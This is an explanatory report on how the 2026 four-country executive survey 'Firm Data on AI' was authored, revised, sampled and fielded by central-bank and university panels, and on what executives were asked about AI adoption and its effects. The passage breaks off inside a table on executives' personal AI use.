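# How the 2026 four-country executive survey on AI ("Firm Data on AI") was designed and fielded

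## The study, its authors and its versions

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues, is an economics working paper on how companies use artificial intelligence and how it has affected their productivity and staffing. Between November 2025 and January 2026, survey teams in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms the same questions. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American non-profit research organisation, circulated the results in February 2026.

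The authors report that 69% of firms were using some form of AI, most often to generate text. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, and average use across all executives was about 1.5 hours a week. Yet more than 90% said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not changed productivity. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, which the authors convert into about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

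All these figures for the effects of AI are respondents' own judgements from a questionnaire. The authors did not calculate them from payrolls or company accounts.

### Some survey terms

How far such judgements can be trusted depends on which firms the teams could reach and how the authors counted the answers. A *sampling frame* is the list of firms from which a survey team chooses those it invites. The German team, for instance, draws on the country's Business Register. The authors point out that their frames exclude new firms and firms yet to open, so their job forecast leaves out any hiring that AI causes at those firms.

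To draw a *stratified sample*, researchers sort a list of firms into groups, such as size bands or industries, and pick firms from every group. Because most companies are small, a simple random draw would include very few large ones. A *panel* is a set of respondents who agree to answer repeatedly. This lets researchers compare what an executive predicted a year earlier with what then happened at that firm, as Yotzov and colleagues do for sales and employment.

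*Weighting* means counting some answers more than others in an average. In a US Census Bureau survey that the authors cite, about 5% of businesses used AI in February 2024, but the figure was 9% when each business counted in proportion to its workforce. *Labour productivity* is the amount a firm produces per worker, which in this study means sales volume divided by the number of employees.

### Who wrote the paper and who ran the surveys

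The NBER did not conduct any of the surveys. In its *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a short summary of the study from May 2026, the source line under a chart reads "Researchers' calculations using data from multiple surveys." Two authors, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, work at Stanford University and are also affiliated with the NBER. The NBER circulates working papers as drafts "for discussion and comment purposes", before peer review and without the review that its board of directors gives to official NBER publications.

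Four bodies collected the firm data:

- The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (the Atlanta Fed), one of the regional banks of the US central banking system, runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty.
- The Bank of England runs the Decision Maker Panel.
- The Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, runs the Bundesbank Online Panel of Firms.
- Macquarie University in Sydney runs the Business Outlook Scenarios Survey.

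The teams added a block of AI questions to four existing surveys of executives, none of which began as a study of AI. The American survey dates from 2014, the British from 2016, the German from 2020 and the Australian from 2024.

The February and March versions have 13 authors. Seven work at the three central banks: Kevin Foster, Aaron Jalca, Brent Meyer and Michael Navarrete at the Atlanta Fed, Ivan Yotzov and Philip Bunn at the Bank of England, and Pawel Smietanka at the Bundesbank. Ben Zhe Wang is at Macquarie. The other five work at universities that didn't run any of the four surveys. Bloom and Davis are at Stanford, and Davis is also at the Hoover Institution, a research institute on campus. Jose Maria Barrero is at the business school of the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), Paul Mizen is at King's College London, and Gregory Thwaites is at the University of Nottingham.

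The roles of data collector and co-author overlap a little in practice. A team at Nottingham telephones British firms to invite them onto the Bank of England's panel, and the Atlanta Fed's page for "Firm Data on AI" lists Bloom and Davis as visiting scholars there.

The authors thank the Economic and Social Research Council (a British public funder), the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs for funding, but do not break the funding down by survey. They write in their own names, not on behalf of the central banks, although the Bank of England holds the copyright. At least one author has disclosed further relationships "of potential relevance for this research", with details on the NBER's website.

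### How the press credited it

Many news reports overstated the NBER's role. ITPro wrote of a "massive survey by" the bureau, "which asked 6,000 executives" about their use of AI. The same mistake appears in The Week's *Is AI really enabling productivity gains?*, and heise online's *AI in companies* credits only the NBER. There were four surveys, each with its own way of finding firms, rather than one international poll run by one organisation. The reports also leave out the central banks' sponsorship, which the authors regard as a large part of why senior executives take part.

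Rogelberg (2026), in *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment*, got the bureau's role right. Writing in Fortune, she described a study "published this month by" the NBER and drawing on "various business outlook surveys", but did not name the bodies behind them. (The CEOs of the headline also include finance chiefs and other managers.)

Six months later, Fortune credited the paper differently. Mark Ma's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) called it an "Atlanta Federal Reserve study" and linked to the NBER's file. The Atlanta Fed supplied the US data and four of the 13 authors, but its survey brings in about 1,000 responses a month, so it accounts for roughly a sixth of the executives in the study. A credit that also named the Bank of England, Stanford and ITAM would cover nine of the authors but still leave out the Bundesbank and Macquarie,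 which brought in around half of the responses (about 3,100 of nearly 6,000).

AI News (2026) probably gives the best press credit, naming the NBER as publisher and the teams at the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie as producers. It omits the other universities but identifies where the data came from. The authors' own credits have been less precise. The title slide of *The Impact of AI on Productivity* (2026), a talk by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues for the San Francisco Fed in March, lists seven institutions but omits ITAM. A later slide credits "Team Central Banks" with collecting the data, which leaves out Macquarie.

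### The versions

The paper first came out in February 2026, as NBER Working Paper 34836 and in the Hoover Institution's own series. Yotzov and colleagues revised the NBER version in March and gave it a new abstract. The Atlanta Fed used the old abstract when it issued the paper as its Working Paper 2026-3 on 24 March, and the San Francisco Fed's listing still showed the old abstract in July.

The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago published another version, with a third, shorter abstract whose only numerical result is the 69% adoption rate. This version lists the authors alphabetically, so a citation to Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) can look like a reference to a separate study. Affiliations are also inconsistent. The Chicago listing places Davis at the University of Chicago, and the Atlanta Fed's page places Smietanka at the Bank of England in one place and at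 the Bundesbank in another.

The February and March abstracts differ in several places:

| | February abstract | March abstract |
|---|---|---|
| What is new | "first representative international data" | "new evidence" |
| Who answered | "CFOs, CEOs and executives from stratified firm samples" | "senior business executives" |
| What the authors found | "four key facts" | "four main results" |
| Firms using AI | "around 70%" | "69%" |
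| Executives who never use AI | "one quarter" | no figure |
| No effect on employment or productivity | "over 80%" | "nine-in-ten" |
| Expected effects on productivity, output and employment | +1.4%, +0.8%, −0.7% | the same |

The wording changed from "over 80%" to "nine-in-ten", but the data stayed the same. Yotzov and colleagues give the same two figures in the body of both the Hoover issue and the March revision, more than 90% for employment and 89% for productivity. The country figures behind them also match.

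A likely explanation is the February wording, "no impact on either employment or productivity", which can refer to firms that reported neither effect. If a little over 90% saw no effect on jobs and 89% saw none on productivity, the share that saw neither effect must be between about 79% and 89%, and "over 80%" would be a fair description. "Nine-in-ten" rounds the two separate figures. The authors do not say which reading they intended in February. Both numbers reached the press, with "over 80 percent" in heise online and "nearly nine-in-ten" in ITPro, so someone comparing the two articles could easily conclude that the finding had changed.

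Dropping "representative" and "stratified" from the abstract is harder to interpret. The authors still refer to "our large representative sample of senior executives" in the March text, but they softened the claim in places. In February they described the American survey as targeting managers at "a representative sample of firms". By March it "aims to cover a broadly representative sample". They also cut from the introduction their argument that the surveys were "stratified based on the firm population" and therefore more representative than some other sources. Their descriptions of the four surveys don't specify the groups within which each team sampled in either version, and they refer readers to separate papers for the American, British and German surveys. The more limited description in the March abstract is therefore closer to what the paper documents.

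Other changes in the March version make the claims more careful. The abstract attributes the reports of little impact to executives rather than firms, which is more exact because executives answered the survey. The authors also explain why they asked executives, arguing that nobody can foresee how AI will affect every part of the economy, but a senior manager is likely to have an informed view of one firm. They expanded the caveat on the 1.75 million jobs as well. They moved the warning that AI might create jobs at new firms from a footnote in the February version to the main text, and added that the executives were not forecasting any jobs that might follow elsewhere if higher productivity raises people's incomes.

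"Firm Data on AI", by Yotzov and colleagues, was still available from the NBER in its March revision on 25 August 2026. That file and the NBER's listing for the paper name the same 13 authors. The authors plan to repeat the AI questions twice a year from 2026 onwards, so the figures from the winter of 2025–26 are meant to be the first four-country round of a series.

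## How the US and UK panels find and recruit executives

The American Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) and the British Decision Maker Panel (DMP) recruit people in much the same way. Staff pick a firm from a list, contact it and ask for someone senior in finance. If that person agrees to join, they get a link to a short online questionnaire every month. Most of the questions are about the firm's own sales and staffing, so people did not join to give their views on AI. This removes a common source of bias in single-topic surveys.

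### The American panel

The Atlanta Fed sent out the first SBU questionnaire in July 2014, and by 2026 it was getting about 1,000 responses a month. Guynn, who manages the Atlanta Fed's surveys, explains where the firms come from in *Constructing a representative sample frame using commercial data providers* (2024). The Atlanta Fed would ideally work from a complete census of businesses, but it has to buy lists of firms and contacts from data companies. These lists are expensive and often out of date, and they lean towards larger and older firms.

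The bank bought contacts from Dun & Bradstreet until 2021, at a dollar each. It then tried a cheaper supplier, Data Axle, and found that more than 40% of the contacts were bad. In 2023 it moved to ZoomInfo, which also supplies direct phone numbers and email addresses. By 2024 monthly SBU responses had risen by 80% in a year, from about 500 to just over 900, so a good part of the panel that answered the AI questions in November 2025 had probably joined since the switch.

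The SBU sample is stratified by sector and firm size to mirror economic activity rather than the number of firms. Guynn shows a grid of 14 sectors and 12 size bands that divides an order of 30,000 contacts among 168 groups according to their shares of GDP. Firms with fewer than ten employees account for about 10% of the contacts, and firms with 5,000 or more account for about 4%. The procedure used to be simpler. In the survey's August 2022 methodology document, Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2022) say the team drew firms at random within sectors from a list that matched each sector's share of GDP. They mention no separate draw by size.

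At each firm, the recruiters look first for a chief financial officer or a controller, the manager in charge of the accounts. If the firm has neither, as is the case at many small firms, they try the chief executive or another senior manager. They phone to confirm the person's job title and company before adding them to the panel. Since the move to ZoomInfo, they have also sent unsolicited emails, which help them verify identities and get past gatekeepers.

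About 49% of the people recruiters reached between 2014 and 2020 agreed to join. Altig and colleagues put the share of members who answered at least once at 62% in one place and 66% in another. Together, these rates suggest that only around three in ten of the people reached ever completed a questionnaire. That estimate excludes everyone the recruiters failed to reach, for instance because the list had a wrong number.

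The typical firm in the panel is medium-sized. Half of the responses up to July 2022 came from firms with 103 employees or fewer, and about a tenth from firms with nine or fewer, which would be too small for the British panel. The journal article on the survey, *Surveying business uncertainty* by Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2022), describes a panel drawn from all 50 states and every major industry except farming.

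### The British panel

The Bank of England launched the DMP in August 2016, at first to help assess how the decision to leave the European Union was affecting businesses. *The Decision Maker Panel* (Bunn, Bloom and colleagues, 2024), a user's guide to the survey, reports an average of about 2,500 responses a month since 2022, though this fell to around 2,300 in 2024.

The British recruiters work from a better list. UK companies must file annual accounts with a public registry, Companies House, and a commercial database called FAME holds their accounts data. The DMP's sampling frame consists of the active businesses in FAME with at least ten employees, including charities and other non-profits. It contained about 73,000 firms before an update in June 2024. The Bank of England's *Decision Maker Panel* (2025), an entry in the official data catalogue, still gives the number as 48,000, probably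 the size of an earlier version.

The original sampling frame included only firms with at least ten employees, a listed phone number, some basic accounting data and published accounts from at least one of the previous three years. It excluded subsidiaries of other UK companies. The team initially left out farming, mining, finance and public administration, but added the first three in 2018. It later relaxed the phone-number rule.

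The DMP is less clearly a stratified sample than the SBU. Bunn and colleagues describe a random draw from the whole frame, but when they explain the weights, they refer to 28 groups "used in creating the sample", which combine 14 industries with two size bands (10 to 249 employees, and 250 or more). This suggests that they stratified by industry and size, but they don't explain how many firms they drew from each group. Even without stratification, a random draw from a frame this large would give a fair cross-section, as long as the firms that agree to join resemble those that decline.

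A team at the University of Nottingham makes the calls, asking for the finance chief or, if that person is unavailable, the chief executive. As in the US, they use the call to confirm the person's position and company. A new member fills in an introductory questionnaire about the firm, and the team then randomly assigns the firm to one of three groups for the monthly survey.

The median firm in the DMP had 76 employees between 2017 and 2023, and the average was 525 because the panel includes some very large companies. Yotzov and colleagues give a median of about 100 in their diagram of the process. The median firm was 19 years old, and only 2% of the firms were listed on a stock exchange.

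### The monthly questionnaire and dropout

Once people have joined, the two surveys follow a similar routine, which keeps the burden on them low:

| | SBU (United States) | DMP (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| When the link goes out | Monday of the second full week of the month | Usually the first Friday of the month |
| Time allowed | Two weeks | 15 days |
| Reminders | Up to three | Two |
| Time it takes | About five minutes on average | About seven and a half minutes (median) |
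| Regular topics | Sales and employment, in alternate months | Sales and prices, then employment and wages, then investment, over three months |

Both teams add special questions on topical subjects such as AI. DMP members must answer every question before submitting the questionnaire, so everyone who submitted it answered all the AI questions they received.

The published response rates, 43% for the SBU and just over 20% for the DMP, aren't directly comparable because the teams calculate them differently. The DMP rate is the share of all questionnaires sent out in a month that come back complete, and many of those go to members who stopped replying long ago. Among members who had completed at least one questionnaire in the previous 12 months, the rate is 50–55%. The SBU team also counts partly completed questionnaires as responses. Neither rate includes people who declined to join the panel,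 so neither is the share of invited executives who took part.

Response rates in the US panel vary by firm size and sector. Altig and colleagues report a monthly response rate of 31% at firms with one to four employees, 51% at firms with 50 to 249, and 43% at firms with 1,000 or more. Members in education and health care replied about 30% of the time, compared with 52% in leisure and hospitality.

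Much of the dropout in the US comes early. Of the members who had received at least one questionnaire, 62% had answered at least once, 44% at least twice and 31% at least four times, though some of the others had only just joined. To prevent dropout, the British team telephones members who have not responded for three months, those who started a questionnaire without submitting it, and those whose email address no longer works. It also sends every member a monthly summary of the results. Since 2022 it has focused more on keeping members than on finding new ones, and only about 100 new firms have joined each month.

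The UK panel therefore has a large core of regular respondents. By mid-2024, the average responding firm had completed 34 questionnaires, and about 3,000 firms had completed at least 25. These regular respondents know how the survey works and are used to giving numbers about their own firm, but the group excludes people who dropped out.

### How the panels compare with each economy

Yotzov and colleagues compare the SBU's mix of firms across 12 industries and nine regions with the 2022 Economic Census, an official survey of American businesses, and describe the match as close. For the UK, they use the Business Register, the official list of firms, and report that the DMP matches the industry mix of the economy.

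Bunn and colleagues find that finance and insurance firms and professional and scientific firms each have a slightly too large share of the UK panel's employment. In the AI survey, these two industries had the highest rates of AI use in the UK, at 86% and 87% respectively, against 71% of UK firms overall. An unweighted UK average would therefore overstate AI use a little, though the employment weights should correct for that. London's share is also slightly too large, probably because the team records each firm at its head office even when most of its staff work elsewhere.

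Large firms make up a larger share of the panels than of the population of firms. In the UK this is mainly because small firms often lack the accounting data they need to enter the sampling frame. Larger firms are also slightly more likely to respond.

All these comparisons describe the panels over a long period, not the firms that answered the AI questions. The US industry chart covers 6,835 firms, several times the number that reply in any one month, and the UK figures are averages for 2017 to 2025. The mix of firms responding in a single winter could have been somewhat different, especially in the fast-growing US panel.

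### Who answers

In the UK panel, 64% of respondents are finance chiefs, 14% are chief executives and 15% hold other senior management posts, for a total of 93%. The same three groups make up 70% of the US panel, so the March abstract's phrase "senior business executives" describes the British data better than the American. These figures are long-run averages, and the American one ends in January 2025, ten months before the AI questions went out.

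The large share of finance chiefs affects what the survey can measure well. A finance chief should know the firm's sales and headcount, and Bunn and colleagues argue that in a firm of about 75 people, the finance chief or chief executive will generally understand the overall direction of the business very well. That seems right for the typical firm but less convincing for a company with several thousand employees, where staff may be using AI in ways the finance department doesn't know about. Large firms also count for more in the results when answers are weighted by employment.

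The finding that executives use AI for about 1.5 hours a week mostly reflects use by finance chiefs, at least in the UK. Chief executives used AI more often than other respondents in both the US and the UK.

### Why the authors prefer unpaid respondents

Neither panel pays its members, which Yotzov and colleagues regard as an advantage because payment gives people a reason to pretend to be executives. They suggest that SBU members take part to share their views, maintain a relationship with the Federal Reserve and see the results, and perhaps also out of civic duty.

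Many online surveys recruit from a survey company's large pool of paid volunteers and use the volunteers' own answers to decide who qualifies. Suppose a pool of 10,000 people includes 100 senior executives. If just 4% of the others claim to be executives to get the fee, about 400 impostors will join the 100 real executives, and 80% of the sample will be fake even though nearly everyone in the pool told the truth.

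*Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) describes this pattern, in which most people answer the screening questions truthfully but most of those who end up in the study are impostors. Yotzov and colleagues cite the paper for impostor shares "as high as 80%". As further evidence, they cite *Fraud in Online Surveys* (Bell and Gift, 2023), which also concerns a survey aimed at a small part of the population.

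Recruiting by telephone largely avoids the problem of people posing as executives. The recruiters call a real firm and ask for the person who holds a particular job, so strangers cannot volunteer. Atlanta Fed staff also verify identities when people join, though an executive could later pass the monthly email to an assistant. The assistant would still work at the firm, so this is a much smaller problem than an invented executive.

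Chandler and Paolacci's paper, in a psychology journal, and Bell and Gift's, in a political science journal, don't measure how many fake executives there are in business surveys. The 80% is also the top of a range rather than a typical figure. The same logic should still apply to any paid survey that relies on people's own word about their jobs, because senior executives are rare and it is easy to claim to be one.

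The concern about impostors applies less well to official surveys. In a footnote to the February version, Yotzov and colleagues contrasted two estimates of AI use in business, about 88% from the consulting firm McKinsey and about 9% from the US Census Bureau. They questioned whether the people in McKinsey's survey, which they described as a paid internet survey, were really executives. They objected to the Census survey, which is unpaid, for a different reason, saying that the people who fill it in usually aren't executives and may not know about their firm's AI use. They did not show that impostors explain any part of the gap. The March version drops the footnote and lists respondents' incentives as just one of several likely reasons why estimates differ.

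### Which firms and people the panels miss

The DMP covers around 4% of all British private-sector employment and about 6% of employment at firms with more than ten employees. These figures imply that roughly a third of private-sector jobs are at firms too small to meet the panel's ten-employee minimum. The SBU includes very small firms, but they are less likely to reply.

Leaving out the smallest firms probably makes AI look more widespread than it is. Among the British firms in the study, AI use is about two percentage points higher for each doubling in employees. Larger firms also expect AI to cut more jobs and raise productivity more. If these patterns continue below ten employees, a survey of all firms would find lower use and smaller expected effects.

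Missing some new firms could have the opposite effect on the adoption figure. New firms take time to appear on commercial lists, and in the UK they can't enter the sampling frame until they have published accounts. Younger firms in the study use AI slightly more, with a gap of about one percentage point for a ten-year difference in age, but the pattern reverses among firms of similar size, pay and productivity. It is therefore hard to guess how including more start-ups would have changed the adoption figure.

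People who agree to take part in a voluntary, unpaid survey may also differ from those who refuse. The British frame makes this easier to check, because the researchers have accounts data for firms that never answered as well as for those that did. Bunn and colleagues find that larger, older and more productive firms are more likely to respond, but the differences are small. Weighting can correct for the difference in size, but it does not adjust for productivity. Because more productive firms use AI more, the UK adoption figure may still be slightly too high.

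They also checked for bias on Brexit, because people felt strongly about it. The local vote on leaving the European Union had no clear relationship with whether firms responded. In the panel, 24% of members said they had viewed Brexit positively at the time of the referendum, compared with 23% of people with a similar background to finance chiefs who had voted to leave in a separate election study. During the pandemic, response rates did not change more in the industries that Covid-19 hit hardest.

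This is good evidence that the DMP doesn't attract people with one particular outlook. Yotzov and colleagues report no equivalent test for AI, and one would be harder to run because company accounts don't show whether a firm uses AI. In the US, about half of the people reached declined to join the SBU. The SBU team can compare response rates among its members but has published much less about those who refused.

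Neither panel includes firms that have closed. Executives judged how AI had affected their firms over three years, so the results omit any jobs lost at companies that AI helped put out of business in that time. The DMP team also removes firms that have shrunk to fewer than three employees, although these account for only about 0.5% of its data.

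## How the German and Australian panels differ

The American and British teams phone a firm and confirm who they are talking to before signing that person up. The German team makes first contact by letter. Yotzov and colleagues don't explain how the Australian team finds its respondents, and there are signs that the team may pay them. The German and Australian panels supplied about half of the study's responses, so these differences affect the four-country averages as well as comparisons between countries.

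### How German firms enter the panel

The Deutsche Bundesbank started the Bundesbank Online Panel of Firms (BOP-F) in June 2020 and runs it with the survey company forsa. It draws firms from Germany's Business Register. According to Yotzov and colleagues, a firm in almost any industry is eligible if it has more than €12,500 in annual turnover or at least one employee. The firm also needs a full address, since the first invitation goes by post.

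Under the rule as written, a firm with one employee qualifies whatever its turnover, and a business with no employees can qualify on turnover alone. The survey's data report (Boddin, Köhler and Smietanka, 2022, *Bundesbank Online Panel*) and the documentation for its spring 2024 data (Schmidt, Smietanka and colleagues, 2025, *Bundesbank Online Panel*) both give a higher turnover threshold of €22,000. Yotzov and colleagues don't explain the difference, but either threshold lets in very small businesses.

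The sampling frame contains about a million firms. The Bundesbank could not use around 12% of the original database because details such as address, turnover or number of employees were missing. Boddin and colleagues write that the register data are about two years old by the time of a survey. A firm founded after early 2024 was therefore probably too new to receive an invitation for January 2026.

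The Bundesbank divides firms into 72 groups by industry (six), region (four) and size (three classes), and sends each group a share of the invitations equal to its share of Germany's firms. Every firm therefore has the same chance of selection, and most of those selected are small. The Atlanta Fed's allocation by share of GDP brings in many more large firms.

The Bundesbank made one exception in its first survey, in 2020, when it contacted every firm with more than 200 employees or more than €34 million in turnover. This left large firms overrepresented in the sample. To correct the imbalance, the Bundesbank first weights each firm by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a firm with a one-in-50 chance counts as 50 firms. It then adjusts the weights repeatedly until the totals for region, industry and size match those of the whole population. These weights make the Bundesbank's standard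 results representative of German firms, but Yotzov and colleagues weight the German answers by employment instead.

### The invitation and who answers it

Each envelope is marked "for the attention of the firm's management". In its covering letter, *Survey on economic situation and expectations of enterprises in Germany*, the Bundesbank describes a nationwide study and explains that it wants an accurate picture of the corporate sector. As in the US and the UK, firms are therefore joining a general business survey rather than one about AI. The Bundesbank had already asked regular panel members about AI, though, in late 2024 and in the spring of 2025.

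The survey opens on the first business day of the month and stays open for about three weeks. Firms that haven't replied get a reminder about halfway through, and those that have given an email address get another reminder the day before the deadline. The questionnaire takes 15 to 20 minutes, at least twice as long as the British one.

A letter gives the survey team less control than a phone call over who answers. Outsiders can't easily join the survey, because the letter goes to a registered firm, but Boddin and colleagues don't mention any call to confirm the respondent's identity. The Bundesbank asks respondents for their department and position instead. In the February version of the paper, Yotzov and colleagues reported that over 90% of German respondents held senior posts. In the March version, they simply described the respondents as chief executives and finance chiefs.

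Boddin and colleagues don't report what share of the firms that receive a letter take part, but they do report that about 60% of first-time respondents agree to answer again. The Bundesbank adds new firms every month, so each round mixes regular members with first-time respondents who may never answer again. The British panel has a large core of regular respondents, so its membership is much more stable.

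### Why about 2,500 German firms answered

The BOP-F collects 8,000 to 9,000 responses a quarter, but only about 2,500 firms answered the AI questions, mainly because of how the Bundesbank spreads the survey over the quarter.

The Bundesbank draws a sample for the whole quarter and randomly assigns the new firms to three groups of equal size, A, B and C. A different group receives the questionnaire each month. A firm that first takes part in January gets its next questionnaires in April, July and October. The Bundesbank therefore gets new data every month without asking any firm to respond more than four times a year.

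Yotzov and colleagues used the January 2026 responses, from just one group. A third of 8,000 to 9,000 is about 2,700 to 3,000, and the Bundesbank reports approximately 3,000 firms a month. The AI total is a little lower, and Yotzov and colleagues don't give a reason. Some firms may have skipped the AI questions, since the German questionnaire usually offers "Do not know" and "No answer" to people who try to move on without answering. Fewer firms than usual may also have responded in January.

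The smaller number shouldn't bias the results much. The Bundesbank assigns firms to months at random, so the January group should resemble the other two. It normally keeps the same questionnaire for a whole quarter, so the other groups probably received the AI questions in February and March, too late for a paper that first came out in February.

### The Australian panel

Macquarie University launched the Business Outlook Scenarios Survey (BOSS) as a pilot in June 2024, making it the youngest of the four panels. Wang (2025), who also co-authored *Firm Data on AI*, describes it in *New survey shows businesses see lower inflation rate ahead in 2025* as a monthly panel of 500 businesses of various sizes, industries and states. The survey follows respondents over time, according to Macquarie University's *Business Outlook Scenarios Survey (BOSS)*.

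Most of the regular questions are about the outlook for the economy and the firm. They focus particularly on interest rates and inflation, alongside firms' own sales, employment, costs and prices, according to *Meet the BOSS*, a paper on the survey's design (Wang, Sheen and colleagues, 2026).

The survey targets senior financial decision makers. In Public Accountant's *New survey shows business outlook is weakening and uncertainty rising* (2025), Wang and his colleague John Simon cite finance chiefs and business owners as examples. Yotzov and colleagues report that 87% of respondents are finance chiefs, chief executives or other senior managers. The AI questions ran from 1 to 8 December 2025, and executives from 602 firms took part.

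Yotzov and colleagues call the Australian sample representative but don't name the list of firms it was drawn from, describe how Macquarie recruits respondents, or say directly whether Macquarie pays them. In the February version, they wrote that they "either do not pay respondents, or in the case of Australian data" use "various data checks" against false answers. This suggests that the American, British and German respondents are unpaid and the Australians are paid. The March version drops this sentence but still describes the American and British respondents as unpaid, and it mentions checks only for Australia.

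The survey's speed is also consistent with respondents being paid. Macquarie gets more than 500 responses a month, and in both April and December 2025 it collected them in about eight days. A team can do this by buying access to a survey company's pool of paid respondents. A small group of loyal unpaid members could also respond that quickly, so payment is likely but not certain.

If Macquarie does pay, the checks matter a great deal, because paid surveys attract people who pretend to be executives. Neither version of the paper lists them. Some common checks would do little about impostors. A question that tests attention, for example, catches careless respondents but not careful impostors. Comparing a person's answers from month to month would be more useful, since someone who invents a company may forget how many employees it had, and phoning the firm would be better still.

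### The four panels side by side

| | SBU (United States) | DMP (United Kingdom) | BOP-F (Germany) | BOSS (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | Bank of England | Deutsche Bundesbank, with forsa | Macquarie University |
| Sampling frame | Lists bought from data companies | Active firms in a database of company accounts | Business Register | Not given in *Firm Data on AI* |
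| Minimum size | No stated minimum; includes firms with one to four employees | Ten employees | More than €12,500 turnover or one employee | Not given in *Firm Data on AI* |
| Recruitment | Phone call, with some emails since 2023 | Phone call | Letter to the firm's management | Not given in *Firm Data on AI* |
| Payment | None | None | Apparently none | Probably, but not confirmed |
| Respondents in senior posts | 70% | 93% | Over 90% | 87% |
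| Usual responses | About 1,000 a month | About 2,500 a month | 8,000 to 9,000 a quarter | More than 500 a month |
| Firms answering the AI questions | No separate figure | No separate figure | About 2,500 | 602 |

### What could distort a comparison between countries

German firms can take part with one employee, while British firms need at least ten. Weighting by employment removes much of the effect of this difference, but very small firms together employ many people, and the British results exclude those workers.

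By a rough calculation, the different minimum firm sizes could account for much of the six-point gap in AI use between British firms (71%) and German firms (65%). In the British data, AI use rises by a little over two points with each doubling in employees. If that pattern continues below ten employees, AI use at a five-person firm would be about 15 points lower than at a 500-person firm. If firms with fewer than ten employees carry a quarter of the weight in the German results, and firms with around 500 carry the rest, including the small firms would lower Germany's figure by nearly four points.

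The same calculation explains much less of the gap in job forecasts. British executives expected AI to cut employment by 1.4% over three years, while German executives expected almost no change. Larger British firms expected bigger cuts, but on the same assumptions the small German firms would account for only about 0.2 percentage points of the 1.3-point gap. Yotzov and colleagues suggest that Germany's more regulated labour market may be responsible, but they don't test this.

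Small firms also have fewer possible answers to the employment question. Executives could report a change of less than 5% or more than 5%, but at a firm with ten employees, one job is 10% of the workforce. Such a firm can't gain or lose less than 5% in whole jobs, so an executive who has noticed only a slight effect will probably choose "no impact". This may add a little to Germany's share reporting no effect on employment, which at 95% is the highest of the four countries.

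The surveys also differ in what counts as a firm. The British sampling frame excluded subsidiaries of other UK companies, so one executive normally answers for a whole domestic group. German respondents can identify their firm as a subsidiary or a branch. A large group is more likely than any one of its parts to use AI somewhere, which could raise the British adoption figure relative to the German one. Boddin and colleagues warn that German respondents sometimes have a different business unit in mind from the one in the official records.

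Respondents' seniority probably matters less for comparisons between Germany, Australia and the UK, where similar shares hold senior positions. The share is lower in the US, which could affect the American figures, especially those for personal AI use.

The Australian results need the most caution. Australia had the lowest rate of AI use, at 59%, yet its executives were the most likely to report that AI had affected their firm. About 19% reported an effect on employment, compared with 11% in the US and the UK and 5% in Germany, and 21% reported an effect on productivity, compared with 9% to 11% elsewhere. With 602 Australian firms, the sampling error on these shares is about three percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

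Australia's missing employment weights don't obviously explain the difference either. Without them, small firms have more influence on the result, and in the British data smaller firms expect AI to have smaller effects. Careless answers from paid respondents could produce this pattern, because random clicking moves answers away from "no impact" in both directions. The Australian job forecasts partly fit that explanation, with 16% expecting AI to reduce employment and 16% expecting it to increase. The productivity answers fit less well, since they lean clearly towards gains. Australian firms may also have had a different experience with AI.

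Australia supplied only about a tenth of the responses, so any problems with its panel would have a limited effect on the study's main results. Leaving it out would raise the pooled share of executives reporting no effect on employment by about one percentage point. Germany supplied around two-fifths of the responses, so its panel affects the results much more. Without Germany, the average forecast would be an employment cut of about 1.1% instead of 0.7%.

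## What the executives were asked, and when

The survey teams asked which AI technologies the firm used, how often the executive personally used AI, and how AI had affected, and would affect, the firm's headcount and sales per employee. Yotzov and colleagues describe the AI questions as identical in all four countries, but the German version differed in several details, including which firms received the questions about effects.

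### The firm's use of AI

Executives saw a list of six technologies plus "other" and ticked all those their business "currently" used. They also ticked those they "intend to make use of over the next three years". A firm counted among the 69% that use AI if its executive ticked at least one technology as currently used.

| Technology | Four countries, winter 2025–26 | UK, February–April 2025 | UK, November 2025–January 2026 |
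|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI technology | 69% | 61% | 71% |
| Text generation using large language models | 41% | 29% | 33% |
| Data processing using machine learning | About 30% | 29% | 33% |
| Visual content creation | About 30% | 19% | 29% |
| Image processing using machine learning | 20% | 18% | 25% |
| Robotics | 9% | 13% | 14% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Other | – | 23% | 35% |

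The question sets no minimum amount of use. A firm where one employee occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot counts as a user, just as a bank that checks every payment with machine learning does. "Firm Data on AI" acknowledges that the figure shows how many firms use AI but not how intensively.

The list also includes technologies that many people wouldn't consider AI. Executives decide for themselves what qualifies, so a manufacturer might tick robotics because of a robot arm that repeats one fixed movement. But this can't explain much of the 69%. Even if the firms that ticked robotics or autonomous vehicles used no other AI, removing them would only lower the figure to 57%.

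By the winter, "other" was the most common answer in the UK, but "Firm Data on AI" doesn't explain what the firms that chose it were using. The list has no entry for writing code, transcribing meetings or the AI features in ordinary office software, so some executives may have had these in mind.

Some executives probably left out casual use when reporting their firm's use of AI, even though the wording would include it. About 72% used AI themselves in a typical working week, but only 41% reported that their firm used language models to generate text. So at least 31% used AI personally but didn't tick text generation for their firm. Some of them may have used other kinds of AI, but many were probably using a chatbot and didn't think of it as something their firm had adopted.

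The forecast that 75% of firms will use AI within three years is probably too low. In the UK's three heaviest-using industries, expected use was lower than current use (80% versus 86% in finance and insurance, 84% versus 87% in professional and scientific firms, and 79% versus 83% in information and communications). This is more likely because some executives thought the second part of the question asked only about new technologies, and didn't tick the ones they already had, than because firms plan to give up AI. Data processing using machine learning was the most common choice for the next three years, ahead of text generation.

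### The executive's own use

The teams also asked how often executives "personally use artificial intelligence technologies in a typical working week", with four possible answers. To turn these into an average, Yotzov and colleagues gave each answer a number of hours:

| Answer | Hours assigned | Share of executives | Contribution to the average |
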